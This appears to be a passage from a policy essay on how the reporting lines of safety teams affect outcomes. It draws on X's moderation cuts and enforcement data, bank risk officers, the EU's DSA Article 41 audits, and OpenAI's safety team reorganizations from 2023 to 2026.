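Vijaya Gadde, the chief legal officer, left that October, and Yoel Roth, the head of trust and safety, followed in November. His successor, Ella Irwin, had joined Twitter only in June. In January 2023 the company cut at least a dozen more people in Dublin and Singapore, including the head of site integrity for the Asia-Pacific region. Irwin told Bloomberg that it made more sense to combine teams under one leader, and that Twitter had cut roles in areas without enough "volume" to justify them. She also said it had added staff to handle appeals. Volume is a sensible guide to staffing routine work like spam, but a regional election team may have little to do until an election approaches.

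Irwin resigned in June 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that her reasons weren't clear, although Fortune (2024) noted that a few days earlier Musk had publicly complained about the platform's handling of posts on transgender topics. Her team had acted against *What Is a Woman?*, a documentary by the commentator Matt Walsh that broke the platform's written rules. *Inside the shifting plan at Elon Musk's X* (Robison, 2024) recounts that Musk insisted the film stay up. The team's finding reached the owner without difficulty, and he rejected it.

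In July, X divided its departments between Musk, who oversaw product and engineering, and Linda Yaccarino, his replacement as chief executive, who oversaw the rest, including legal, finance, sales and operations. Dang reports in *X reorganizes trust and safety team under Musk, CEO Yaccarino* that both oversaw trust and safety, and that three leaders below them each ran a part of it. Reporting to both could have helped the safety staff, who need engineers as well as lawyers. But X had no single head of safety to take a finding to either boss, and Musk, as the company's owner, could overrule Yaccarino if they disagreed. About six months later, a source at X told Robison that the team's place in the hierarchy was unclear and that it no longer seemed to be at the top level.

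X was also planning to replace some contract moderators with its own employees. The original plan was to start with 75 people in a city like San Francisco, where X could recruit speakers of many languages, and grow to 500 if they did well. Musk favored Austin, which was cheaper. In January 2024 X announced a center there with 100 moderators. Robison found only about a dozen recruits on LinkedIn, most of whom seemed to have come from Accenture, a firm that supplies contract moderators. At that stage, the center may have changed who employed the moderators more than how many there were.

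In April 2024, about ten months after Irwin left, X made Kylie McRoberts head of safety. She took charge of safety policies, enforcement, new tools and the Austin center, according to MediaPost's *X Fills Head of Safety, Brand Safety Roles*. Musk had dropped "trust" from the job title, calling it a euphemism. Yaccarino left in July 2025. Public records don't seem to show who runs safety at X in 2026 or whom that person reports to.

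### Fewer engineers and slower responses

The most detailed staffing figures come from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, which required X to answer its questions and published the results in January 2024. Between the purchase and the end of May 2023, X's trust and safety staff worldwide, including contractors, fell by 30%, from 4,062 to 2,849. The number of contract moderators fell by 12%, moderators employed directly by X by 52%, and trust and safety engineers by 80%, from 279 to 55.

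The loss of engineers probably mattered most. Even before the purchase, Twitter's misinformation experts had to beg for engineers' time. X then chose to rely more on automated moderation, which engineers have to build and maintain. X may have borrowed engineers from other teams, but safety work would then have depended on whether those teams' managers could spare them.

X also told the regulator that it was taking 20% longer to respond to reports of hateful tweets and 75% longer for hateful direct messages. That is what one would expect after such cuts, but response times are easy to misread. They can get worse just because more reports arrive, and they improve if moderators close reports without reading them properly. They also leave out harmful posts that nobody reports. And if a post gets nearly all its views in the first hour, cutting the response time from 24 hours to 20 helps very few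 people. The number of views a post gets before it is removed is a better measure, because it reflects both the delay and the size of the audience.

X's moderation staff continued to shrink, from 2,294 in November 2023 to 1,352 in the first half of 2025 and 1,059 in the second half, according to its reports under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). X has said that these moderators don't work only on EU matters, although Social Media Today treats the figures as EU staffing levels. In May 2024, after the first drop of almost 20%, the European Commission demanded internal documents on X's moderation resources, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels asks X for answers on content moderation*. By then, X's moderators covered seven of the EU's 24 official languages. Anna Zizola, who leads X's policy work in the EU, told a conference that the safety department had evaluated the change and found automated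 tools more effective than people, according to Euronews (2024). She added that X had hired more staff to disrupt threats.

Zizola's argument could be right, in which case the number of moderators is a poor measure of how safe users are. A former insider told Robison that an AI system could judge tweets with about 98% accuracy, while no company's human moderators did better than about 65%. The source gave no data, and accuracy can mislead when violations are rare. If one post in 1,000 breaks a rule, a system that correctly judges 98% of both good and bad posts will probably catch the bad one and wrongly flag about 20 others. A much smaller share of its flags would be wrong among posts that users had already reported, since more of those break the rules.

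### What X counts as enforcement

X published its first global transparency report under Musk in September 2024. The company suspended nearly 5.3 million accounts in the first half of that year, compared with 1.6 million in the first half of 2022, according to ABC News' *X releases its first transparency report since Elon Musk's takeover*. More than half of the increase came from child exploitation cases, which rose from about 696,000 to about 2.8 million. X suspends people who like or bookmark child exploitation material as well as those who post it, so the increase could reflect more abuse, better detection or broader use of the rule.

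Suspensions for hateful conduct, by contrast, fell by about 98%. Twitter suspended 104,565 accounts for it in the first half of 2022. X suspended 2,361 in the first half of 2024 and 2,326 in the second half, according to its *Global Transparency Report H1 2024* and *Global Transparency Report H2 2024*. Between those two halves of 2024, the number of hateful posts that X "removed or labeled" rose from about 5 million to 6.1 million.

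Most of those posts probably stayed up. X combines hateful conduct with abuse and harassment when it breaks down its penalties. In the second half of 2024, it removed 1.1 million posts in this combined group and labeled 6.4 million. A label restricts how widely a post spreads, under a policy X calls "Freedom of Speech, not Freedom of Reach". Adding labels to removals makes enforcement look stricter than it was, although a label that actually hides a post from most users may achieve much of what removal would.

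X's largest enforcement figure is for spam and platform manipulation, for which it suspended about 336 million accounts in those six months, nearly all automatically. Spammers can also open accounts automatically, so a large share of the suspended accounts may belong to people X had already suspended.

X also publishes a "post violation rate", which was 0.0178% for all rules in the second half of 2024. X calculates it by dividing the posts it acted on by all posts, so it doesn't measure prevalence. X acknowledges that the rate may include wrong decisions and excludes violations it missed. If X had overlooked every hateful post, its violation rate for hateful conduct would have been zero. To estimate prevalence, a company has to review a random sample of the posts people viewed, including posts that nobody flagged. X's report contains no such estimates, but Meta publishes them, which is how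 outsiders know that violent content became more common on Facebook in early 2025.

### How much hateful speech increased

*X under Musk's leadership*, by Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025), provides the best independent evidence. The researchers studied English-language posts from January 1, 2022 to June 9, 2023, a period that includes all of Musk's time as chief executive. They collected posts containing slurs from a prepared list during five random five-minute intervals a day. They then used Perspective, a Google tool that scores the toxicity of text, to filter out milder posts, and removed sexually explicit ones. When they checked 100 of the remaining posts by hand, 91 were clearly harmful, compared with 44 out of 100 before filtering. To measure overall activity, they used posts containing common words such as "thing".

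The weekly average of hateful posts was 50% higher after the purchase, or 44% higher without the worst week. Ordinary posts increased by 8%, so hateful posts became roughly 38% more common relative to everything else. Posts with transphobic slurs rose by 260%, those with racist slurs by 42% and those with homophobic slurs by about 30%.

The study gives inconsistent figures for the growth in likes, but all of them show faster growth on hateful posts than on ordinary ones. Likes on hateful posts rose by 70%, which the abstract calls a doubling. For ordinary posts, the study reports an increase of 4% in one place and 24% in another, and its weekly totals imply about 32%.

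A list of slurs can't capture hatred that people express in coded language, and only 31% of posts on X are in English. *What Are the Politics of a Platform?* (Stray, 2026) reviews several studies that used other methods and found somewhat different patterns. One counted hateful terms in tweets and found that they jumped from 84 an hour in the week before the purchase to 398 just after it, but soon fell most of the way back. Another used software trained to recognize antisemitic posts and found an increase that lasted until at least February 2023. Hateful posts in English almost certainly increased for some months, but the size and length of the increase depend on what a researcher counts as hateful.

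Much less is known about later years. Hickey and colleagues lost access to X's data partway through their study, when the company ended its access program for academics. Stray reports that sampled access to the full stream of posts now starts at $42,000 a month. Stray also found that people inside and outside the company seemed to have lost interest in the question after mid-2023.

### More hateful posts, possibly seen less

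Musk reported a different trend in November 2022, when he posted a chart and wrote that views of hate speech had fallen by a third from their level before a recent spike. He could have been right even if the number of hateful posts had risen, because total views also depend on how many views each post gets. For example, if a platform has 50% more hateful posts but each gets half as many views, total views fall by a quarter.

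X's policy of limiting reach was supposed to reduce views of hateful posts. The analytics firm Sprinklr, using Twitter's internal list of more than 300 slurs, found that toxic posts in January and February 2023 got about a third as many views as other posts. In July 2023 X said it had labeled more than 700,000 hateful posts, which got 81% fewer views than a "healthy" post. Stray says the Sprinklr analysis appears to be direct evidence that the policy worked.

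Hateful posts may always have had small audiences, which is a problem for that interpretation. In Hickey and colleagues' data, the average hateful post got 2.4 likes before the purchase and 2.7 after it, while the average ordinary post got 9.3 before and 10.0 after. Hateful posts got about a quarter as many likes as ordinary ones in both periods, so a gap like Sprinklr's could have existed before Musk changed anything. To show that the policy reduced exposure, X would have to compare hateful posts before and after the change, using the same definition for both. Musk's charts appear to make this comparison, but he never published the definition or the method.

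Likes are an imperfect substitute for views, so the evidence from likes counts somewhat against X's claim but doesn't disprove it. In 2023, posts with more likes tended to have more views, but the correlation was only 0.61. X's algorithm is also designed to show people posts they will like. If it showed hateful posts to a smaller but more sympathetic audience, likes could rise while views fell.

X already has data that could settle the question. The European Commission fined the company €120 million for three breaches of the Digital Services Act, one of which concerned researchers' access to data. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). Whether compliance helps answer the question depends partly on whether researchers can get records going back to 2022.

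### How removals can rise while harm grows

Even accurate enforcement figures can give the wrong impression. Consider an imaginary platform over two years:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Posts that break the rules | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Share removed | 60% | 45% |
| Posts removed | 6,000 | 9,000 |
| Posts left up | 4,000 | 11,000 |

The company could announce a record year for enforcement because removals rose by half, even though the number of harmful posts left up nearly tripled. It is just as easy to mistake a fall in removals for weaker enforcement, since removals also fall when there is less abuse to remove.

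Outsiders usually don't know the total number of violating posts. A company can estimate it by having people review a random sample of all posts, including ones that neither users nor software flagged. It can then calculate how many violating posts remain and what share of the total it catches.

Prevalence avoids the trap too, and it also accounts for how often posts are viewed. Suppose each post left up on the imaginary platform got 100 views in the first year, but only 30 in the second because the company had started limiting their reach. Total views of those posts would fall from 400,000 to 330,000, even though there were 7,000 more of them. Stray thinks views are probably the right measure for hate speech, since hateful posts that few people read may do little damage. That seems reasonable for a general insult, but views work less well for a threat or a stolen intimate photo, which can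 do serious harm even if only one person sees it.

Prevalence can fall simply because people view more harmless content, so a company should also publish the estimated number of harmful views. As with Meta's looser rules in 2025, prevalence also leaves out content the company no longer forbids, such as the deliberate misgendering of transgender people on X after April 2023. Reviewers can correct for this by applying the old rules to new posts for a year or two after a change. It would help if they didn't work for the managers whose performance the results measure.

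Another approach is to report a fixed set of posts and check whether the platform acts on them. In June 2023 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported hateful posts from 100 users. Four days later, X had not acted on 99% of them. The group reported another 300 posts that September, and 86% were still up a week later. The amount of hate on the platform doesn't affect this measure, so it avoids the problem in the table. But campaigners chose the posts, and because both tests took place after the purchase, they don't show whether Twitter had done better before. X sued the group over its research, and a judge dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that the suit was about punishing the defendants for their speech. X has appealed.

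### Why the reporting line can't be isolated

None of these measures can separate the effect of the reporting line from the effects of everything else that changed, a problem called confounding. Within weeks of the purchase, Twitter had lost most of its staff and dropped its policy on COVID-19 misinformation under its new owner. It disbanded its outside safety council and reinstated most of the accounts it had suspended. X told the Australian regulator that it had reinstated about 6,100 accounts, which the regulator understood to mean accounts in Australia alone. The company also reduced the penalties for many violations, even where the definition of a violation stayed the same. Many users left for rival platforms, which changed who was posting.

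The timing makes it even harder to blame the reporting line. Hateful posts began to increase shortly before the purchase. Hickey and colleagues suggest that users may have expected looser rules, but they do not claim to know the cause. Their data end in June 2023, so they don't cover the arrangement that put safety under both Musk and Yaccarino the following month.

The figures on transphobia show the same problem, with only two causes to separate. In April 2023 X removed its protections for transgender people. Transphobic posts surged that month, which also saw a boycott of Bud Light over its advertisement with Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender influencer. The boycott would probably have caused a surge under the old rules, and the new rules probably left more of the posts up. Weekly totals can't show how much each contributed.

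The dispute over the Walsh documentary does show that the head of safety could not enforce the written rule against the owner's wishes. A source familiar with moderation at X went further, telling Robison that the published rules seemed to be a "pretextual smokescreen" for Musk's own decisions. That is one person's opinion, but the documentary dispute is an example. A different reporting line would not have changed the outcome, just as it would not have when Zuckerberg softened the Alex Jones ban.

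A company could isolate the effect of a reporting line with an experiment. It would randomly choose half of its safety teams, each responsible for a different language or product, to report to a new executive, without changing any team's rules, budget, staff or tools. Independent reviewers who didn't know which teams had moved would estimate prevalence in each area before and after. Suppose prevalence fell from 0.10% to 0.07% where the teams had moved and from 0.10% to 0.09% where they hadn't. The best estimate of the effect would be a reduction of 0.02 percentage points, because the other 0.01 would probably have happened anyway.

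Such an experiment would need enough teams to rule out luck, and the many posts that cross from one language or product to another would complicate it. Budgets would also be hard to keep equal for long, since the new executive would normally set them. The company could fix budgets for a year to measure the effect of the executive's other decisions, then let them change and measure the total effect.

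It would also help to record each safety finding, who received it, what the team recommended and who, if anyone, rejected it. A new reporting line might take months to affect prevalence, but these records could show within weeks whether more findings were reaching someone with the power to act on them.

No platform is known to have run this experiment. The next best evidence would be a comparison between many companies that moved their safety teams without changing owners or cutting staff and similar companies that left theirs in place. TikTok's transfer of safety to operations in 2024 is closer to this than Twitter's case, but it is only one example. Banks offer more cases to compare, because laws and regulators have changed where many of them put their risk officers.

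## Safety officers made independent by law

Like a head of safety, a bank's chief risk officer has to tell colleagues who are making money that they are taking too much risk. The financial crisis of 2007–08 exposed how much risk each bank had taken, so researchers could check whether banks' losses were related to the risk officer's place in the hierarchy. European law now specifies where a similar officer must sit in the hierarchy at the largest platforms, and some newer rules for AI developers are partly based on the same design.

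### Where banks put their risk officers

The most direct measurement comes from *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012). The paper compares governance data on 372 US banks for 2006, the last full year before the crisis, with each bank's stock return from July 2007 to December 2008. It has data on reporting lines for 85 of the larger banks. The risk officer reported directly to the board at seven of these and to the chief executive at six.

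The 85 banks lost 26% on average. After adjusting for size, capital and other features, returns were about 24 percentage points higher at banks whose risk officer reported to the board, and about 28 points lower at banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive, than at banks with neither arrangement. Return on equity followed the same pattern, with differences of roughly 10 and 17 points.

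Those are very large effects to base on 13 banks. If one of the seven had done 50 points better for an unrelated reason, the group's average would have risen by about 7 points. The banks also chose their own structures. A cautious board may want to hear from the risk officer directly and may also avoid risky mortgages, in which case its caution, rather than the reporting line, would explain the better returns. Aebi and his coauthors measured governance before the crisis, so the losses can't have caused the reporting lines, but they acknowledge that they had no valid way to correct for differences they couldn't measure. They also warn that a stronger risk officer may mean lower returns in normal years.

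Their other results suggest that a title or a committee achieves little by itself. Banks with a risk officer on the executive board did no better in the stock market than banks without one. Having a risk committee was associated with returns about 31 points lower, and each meeting it held that year with returns about 5 points higher. By those estimates, a committee had to meet six or seven times a year to offset the lower returns, but the average committee met four times.

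In work published in 2013, Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied the strength of risk management more broadly. According to Aebi and colleagues, who describe an earlier version, they scored 74 large US bank holding companies on an index that included several measures of the risk officer's power. Banks with high scores in 2006 held fewer risky mortgage securities, had a smaller share of bad loans and earned more for the risk they took during the crisis. The index doesn't isolate the reporting line, so this is evidence about powerful risk officers in general. Cautious banks may also have chosen to give their risk officers more power.

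In a later study, however, *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), the sociologists Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin examined 157 large US banks from 1995 to 2010 and found that banks with chief risk officers expanded their use of new, risky derivatives. They suggest that many of the officers wanted to increase shareholders' returns as well as limit risk, and that other managers became less careful once someone else was responsible for risk. The study is about whether a bank had a chief risk officer, not whom the officer reported to, so it doesn't contradict the finding about officers who report to the board. But it is a reason to doubt that appointing an officer makes a company safer.

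In *Reporting for duty*, an article on Risk.net, the governance analyst Bimal Patel saw "no compelling evidence" that a reporting line to the chief executive would have prevented the failures of oversight. His view fits the data on the 85 banks, where that line was associated with worse results. Federal Reserve rules adopted in 2014 nevertheless require the risk officer of a large bank to report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee.

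### The three lines model

Companies often describe these arrangements with the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, last revised in 2020:

- **First line:** managers who run the business and are responsible for its risks.
- **Second line:** risk and compliance specialists who advise those managers, monitor them and challenge their decisions.
- **Third line:** internal auditors, who check everyone else's work and report to the board.

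At a social network, the product manager who launches a friend-suggestion feature is in the first line. A reviewer who asks whether it will show teenagers' accounts to strangers is in the second, and an auditor who later checks a sample of those reviews is in the third.

Trust and safety teams don't fit the model neatly because they do both first-line work, running moderation every day, and second-line work, warning product managers about new features. A head of safety who runs moderation would struggle to judge independently whether it works. EU law deals with this by leaving the trust and safety team where it is and requiring a separate compliance team.

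### What Article 41 requires

The DSA has its strictest rules for platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU, about a tenth of the population. One of these rules is Article 41, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces. It has seven paragraphs:

1. The company must have a compliance function that is independent of its operations. The function needs enough authority, stature and resources, and access to the management body, which is the company's board or equivalent.
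2. The head of compliance must be an independent senior manager who reports directly to the management body and may warn it about risks and violations. The company can't remove the head without the management body's prior approval. Compliance officers must be qualified.
3. The officers cooperate with regulators, organize the yearly audit, advise staff and monitor compliance. They must also ensure that the company identifies its systemic risks, such as harm to children or to elections, and takes "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them.
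4. The company must give regulators the head's name and contact details.
5. The management body is accountable for keeping the function independent and preventing conflicts of interest.
6. The management body must approve and review the company's strategies for these risks at least once a year.
7. The management body must spend enough time on risk management, take an active part in decisions about it and ensure that it has adequate resources.

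Article 41 gives the head of compliance two of the five powers that determine what happens to a safety finding. The head can take a finding directly to the board, bypassing product managers and lawyers, and has some protection against removal. Article 41 does not transfer the other three powers. The management body still decides how much funding is adequate, and the head of compliance gets no authority over launches and no say in exceptions for prominent users.

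The protection against removal also has limits. The company's own board must approve a removal, so the rule offers little protection if the chief executive controls the board. It also covers only the head of compliance, so it would not have protected Ella Irwin, X's former head of trust and safety.

### What the audits concluded

Each of these companies must pay an outside firm to audit its compliance every year (Google, 2025). The auditor's conclusion on each obligation is positive, positive with comments, or negative.

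The most revealing conclusions on Article 41 are in X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), which the consultancy FTI carried out. FTI gave positive conclusions on all seven paragraphs, with comments on two. It was satisfied with the first paragraph even though other departments had repeatedly been slow to respond to the compliance team's requests, which made it "not clear" that the team had enough authority and stature. FTI thought the delays might have occurred because the law was new.

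FTI's comments on the seventh paragraph were more serious. FTI could not confirm that X's management body took an active part in risk decisions, partly because X had redacted the documents that would have shown it. X also provided no evidence about resources. FTI recommended that X keep full minutes of meetings held to review risk assessments.

The conclusion on the third paragraph shows that a positive result can mean little. That paragraph requires compliance officers to ensure effective measures against systemic risks, and FTI gave a positive conclusion on it even though it found X's measures ineffective. FTI explained that X had assigned this duty to the compliance officer, which is much easier to check than whether the officer could carry it out.

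The following year X hired a different firm, BDO, whose *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) gave positive conclusions on all seven paragraphs. BDO found that the compliance team reported directly to the board, whereas FTI had described it as reporting to the chief executive. X may have changed the reporting line, or the auditors may have described the same arrangement differently. The board belongs to the Irish subsidiary that provides X in the EU. The compliance team can warn its directors about an algorithm, but the directors may need Musk's engineers to fix the problem.

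BDO also concluded that X's board had allocated resources to managing systemic risks, apparently after inspecting a list of staff and their titles. Such a list can't show whether those resources were adequate, especially when X was cutting its moderation staff.

Less is public about the other platforms' results on Article 41. Meta (2024) announced that over 90% of the conclusions in its first audit showed full compliance and that none was "adverse", which rules out a negative conclusion on this article. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares 23 services in the second year of audits. Between 88% and 96% of them received a positive conclusion on each paragraph of Article 41, and all the negative conclusions concerned one platform, which KPMG does not name.

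That platform was not X, which had no negative conclusions that year. It probably wasn't YouTube, Facebook or Instagram either, because the duty falls on the company, and Google and Meta each run several of the services. A failure at either company would probably have appeared in more than one audit. TikTok has only one such service, so this reasoning doesn't rule it out.

There are reasons not to rely heavily on these results. BDO states that X was responsible for interpreting the requirements and developing benchmarks for them, and DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that platforms defined their own benchmarks. Companies can also replace a critical auditor. According to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), FTI was unusual in giving negative opinions on subjects that the European Commission was already investigating,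 and X replaced FTI while the other companies kept their auditors. BDO, the new auditor, gave no conclusion on ten obligations under investigation, including the main ones on assessing and reducing risks. X may have had other reasons for the change.

A third round of audits came out in late 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) calls the documents legalistic, long and often hard to understand. Its publisher, Tech Policy Press, has built a library where people can search them with an AI assistant.

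### What a compliance officer can and can't stop

A compliance officer's strongest argument against a launch is that it would be illegal. The DSA requires a risk assessment before a company introduces a feature that could seriously affect systemic risks. If a product team hasn't done one, the officer can tell the board that launching would expose the company to a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Once the team has assessed the risks and proposed safeguards, the officer can still argue that the safeguards are too weak, but someone else decides whether to launch.

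A known risk can therefore continue for years. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (December 3, 2026), the European Commission accused Meta of failing to protect users from scam advertisements shown billions of times in the EU. Meta had identified the risk, but it remained largely unchanged over the company's first four yearly risk assessments. Among other failures, the Commission cited weak detection of fake accounts that posted scam ads in bulk.

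These findings are preliminary, and Meta can still contest them. They don't mention Article 41 or reveal what Meta's compliance officers told the board. But the board had to review the company's risk strategies every year, so it should have had several chances to learn about the problem. If the Commission is right, the information was in the annual reports, but Meta didn't put adequate safeguards in place. Stricter checks on advertisers would probably have reduced Meta's revenue, and Article 41 doesn't give a compliance officer the power to impose them.

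### Britain's accountable person

Britain's Online Safety Act relies on codes written by the regulator, Ofcom. Under the code on illegal content, which took effect in March 2025, every provider should name a person who is accountable to its most senior governing body for meeting the safety duties. At large services, the governing body should also review risk management every year. Codes on protecting children, which took effect that July, contain similar governance measures.

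Services that are large or face several kinds of risk should set out senior managers' responsibilities in writing, track new kinds of harm and train their staff. Large services that face several kinds of risk should also have an internal monitoring and assurance team that reports to the governing body or an audit committee. Companies may depart from the codes if they meet their legal duties in another way.

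The codes therefore regulate two reporting lines, but they neither require the accountable person to be independent of the business nor protect that person from removal. A head of product could hold the role. That person would have a conflict of interest, but could also delay a launch or assign engineers to a problem, which an independent compliance officer in the EU generally can't.

### The rules for AI developers

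Article 41 now applies to an AI lab's product. In August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). The duties begin four months after the company is notified, so OpenAI needs an independent head of compliance for ChatGPT from around the end of 2026. That person's job covers risks such as illegal content and harm to children on a service used in Europe. It would mostly not cover a threshold finding about an unreleased model.

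Three other sets of rules cover the most advanced models directly:

| Rules | Status | Duties inside the company | Who reports to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, published in July 2025 | Assign responsibility for severe risks | Partly regulated |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and set up a channel for anonymous reports | Not regulated, except that directors must receive the reports |
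| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Publish a safety framework | Not regulated |

Companies can use the EU code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission could enforce the Act's duties for these models with fines from August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused.

Its section on responsibility closely follows the three lines model. A board committee or another independent body oversees the company's work on severe risks. Executives who run research or product development are responsible for managing the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work and must not also run research or product development. An internal auditor or equivalent gives the board assurance that the process is adequate.

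The code's most useful contribution to this problem is separating monitoring from product development, so that one executive can't both build a model and check how the company handles its risks. But the monitoring executive can still report to a chief executive who wants to release the model. The code doesn't give the monitoring executive authority over launches or the protection from removal that Article 41 gives a platform's head of compliance. A company can also propose a different allocation of responsibilities, but it would have to justify the change.

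California's law applies most fully to companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, including its internal governance and how it reviews safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. The law lets the company choose its reporting lines, but requires it to give employees a way to report dangers anonymously. The company must share those reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, so a safety finding can reach the board even if the employee's manager doesn't want it to.

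New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance but did not specify whom those staff should report to.

A California developer can still make a reporting line harder to change by writing it into its framework, because the law requires the company to follow what it publishes. If the framework gave the head of safety a direct line to the board, the company would have to publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days. The company could also leave the reporting line out of the framework and change it without notice.

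## OpenAI's safety reorganizations, 2023 to 2026

None of these laws stops an AI developer from reorganizing its safety staff, and OpenAI has done so repeatedly since 2023. It has closed three safety teams and, according to the Financial Times, a fourth. By July 2026, its interim head of safety systems reported to an executive responsible for both research and safety.

### Three teams in place of one

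Until 2023, OpenAI had a trust and safety team like a social network's. Its head, Dave Willner, left in July 2023. By December, three teams divided the safety work, as Maginative's *OpenAI Outlines “Preparedness Framework” to Systematically Track and Mitigate AI Safety Risks* describes. Safety Systems dealt with misuse of current models. Superalignment studied how to keep future, superintelligent models safe. Preparedness evaluated the dangers of the most advanced models under development.

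Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, ran the Superalignment team with Jan Leike. Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor, ran Preparedness, and Lilian Weng ran Safety Systems. Public accounts don't make clear whom Mądry and Weng reported to. Separating the teams may have kept long-term research from losing staff to daily emergencies, but nobody below the top executives seems to have been responsible for all three.

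Superalignment had the most generous promise of resources, 20% of the company's computing power, but it lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported Leike's criticism of the company's safety culture. According to Lawfare, Leike also wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute". If so, the public pledge did not give the team's leaders control of their budget.

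Others left more quietly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit that April, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly human-level abilities across most tasks, and that only about 16 remained by August. He described people "individually giving up" rather than a coordinated walkout. These numbers are one former employee's estimates and don't show how many people OpenAI hired for similar work.

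In October 2024 OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, had just resigned. Both teams closed as their leaders left, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI ended the work because the leaders had gone or the leaders left because the work was losing support.

The Mission Alignment team started around the same time under Joshua Achiam and lasted 16 months. In February 2026, Ropek (2026) reported in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* that OpenAI had given its members other roles and made Achiam "chief futurist". As with Facebook's Civic Integrity team, the staff stayed but no longer had a head who could speak for their work. According to Gizmodo, Achiam resigned in July, a few days before the news that the head of safety systems was also leaving.

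### Three heads of Preparedness

Mądry ran Preparedness until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had led Facebook's Responsible AI team, took over. Candela had left the role by April 2025.

OpenAI did not announce who was in charge after that. When the newsletter Obsolete asked, a spokesperson said that Sandhini Agarwal had been leading the Safety Advisory Group for two months. The spokesperson described Agarwal as "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including judgements about which safeguards a model needed. Even inside the company, a former employee told Obsolete, "I could never really tell what we had promised", or who was working on it. An employee who finds a serious problem needs to know both what the company has promised and who is working on it.

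About ten months later, in February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness, a job he held for about five months. Preparedness had three heads in less than three years, which is high turnover for a job that involves telling senior colleagues to wait. A new head has to learn which executives will support an objection, and may not have been at the company when it made its earlier promises.

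### Safety moves into research

OpenAI reportedly put its safety teams under Mark Chen, the chief research officer, in March 2026. On July 10, WIRED reported on a memo in which Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and head of alignment, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head, reporting to Glaese.

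Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 and succeeded Weng in 2024. According to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, his work included the preparedness evaluations. Preparedness had started alongside Safety Systems in 2023, but by the time he left it had apparently become part of Safety Systems, or at least answerable to it. After July, a finding about a dangerous model would go from the testers to Jain, then to Glaese, and probably to Chen before it reached Sam Altman, the chief executive. The Safety Advisory Group offers a second route, but OpenAI's leaders decide whether to accept its advice.

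Agarwal also left in July, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left around the same time, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*. OpenAI was then preparing to go public and replacing many of its senior executives. One source told Axios that people viewed the departures as a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders. That remark also covered sales and operations executives, so it is weak evidence of why the safety leaders left.

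### What happened to Preparedness

The Financial Times and OpenAI disagreed in August over whether OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team. The newspaper reported that OpenAI did so at the end of July and gave the team's work to senior staff in existing teams, with different people responsible for biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI says the team still exists and that the research leaders for each risk report to Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report, according to The Next Web, which published both accounts.

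In both accounts, specialists in different risks lead separate parts of the work, and Scandinaro no longer runs Preparedness. He moved to studying AI systems that improve themselves. The accounts differ on whether the remaining specialists are still a team. OpenAI reasonably argues that people who share a manager can be a team.

If OpenAI's account is right, the change may have shortened the reporting path for some findings, because a biologist who used to go through the head of Preparedness can now go directly to Jain. But Jain is also responsible for the rest of safety, including ordinary misuse. Under the old arrangement, one executive worked only on catastrophic risk and could compare the evidence on biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement. The Next Web wrote in its original article that no single team now had the whole picture. Jain, whom OpenAI named in its reply, could have it,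 but OpenAI did not say how much time she has for this work or whether anyone below her combines the results.

### From a test result to a release

OpenAI's written procedure has changed less than its safety teams. Testers still send their results to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company. It advises the executives who make the decision, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them.

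OpenAI announced the committee in May 2024, the month it dissolved Superalignment. Altman was one of its first members but left it that September. In a statement on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee can delay a major release until the company has resolved safety concerns.

Agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware strengthened this power in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation under a nonprofit foundation. The agreements required the committee to remain part of the nonprofit's board. The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. On questions of safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon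 professor Zico Kolter, can also observe meetings of the corporation's board.

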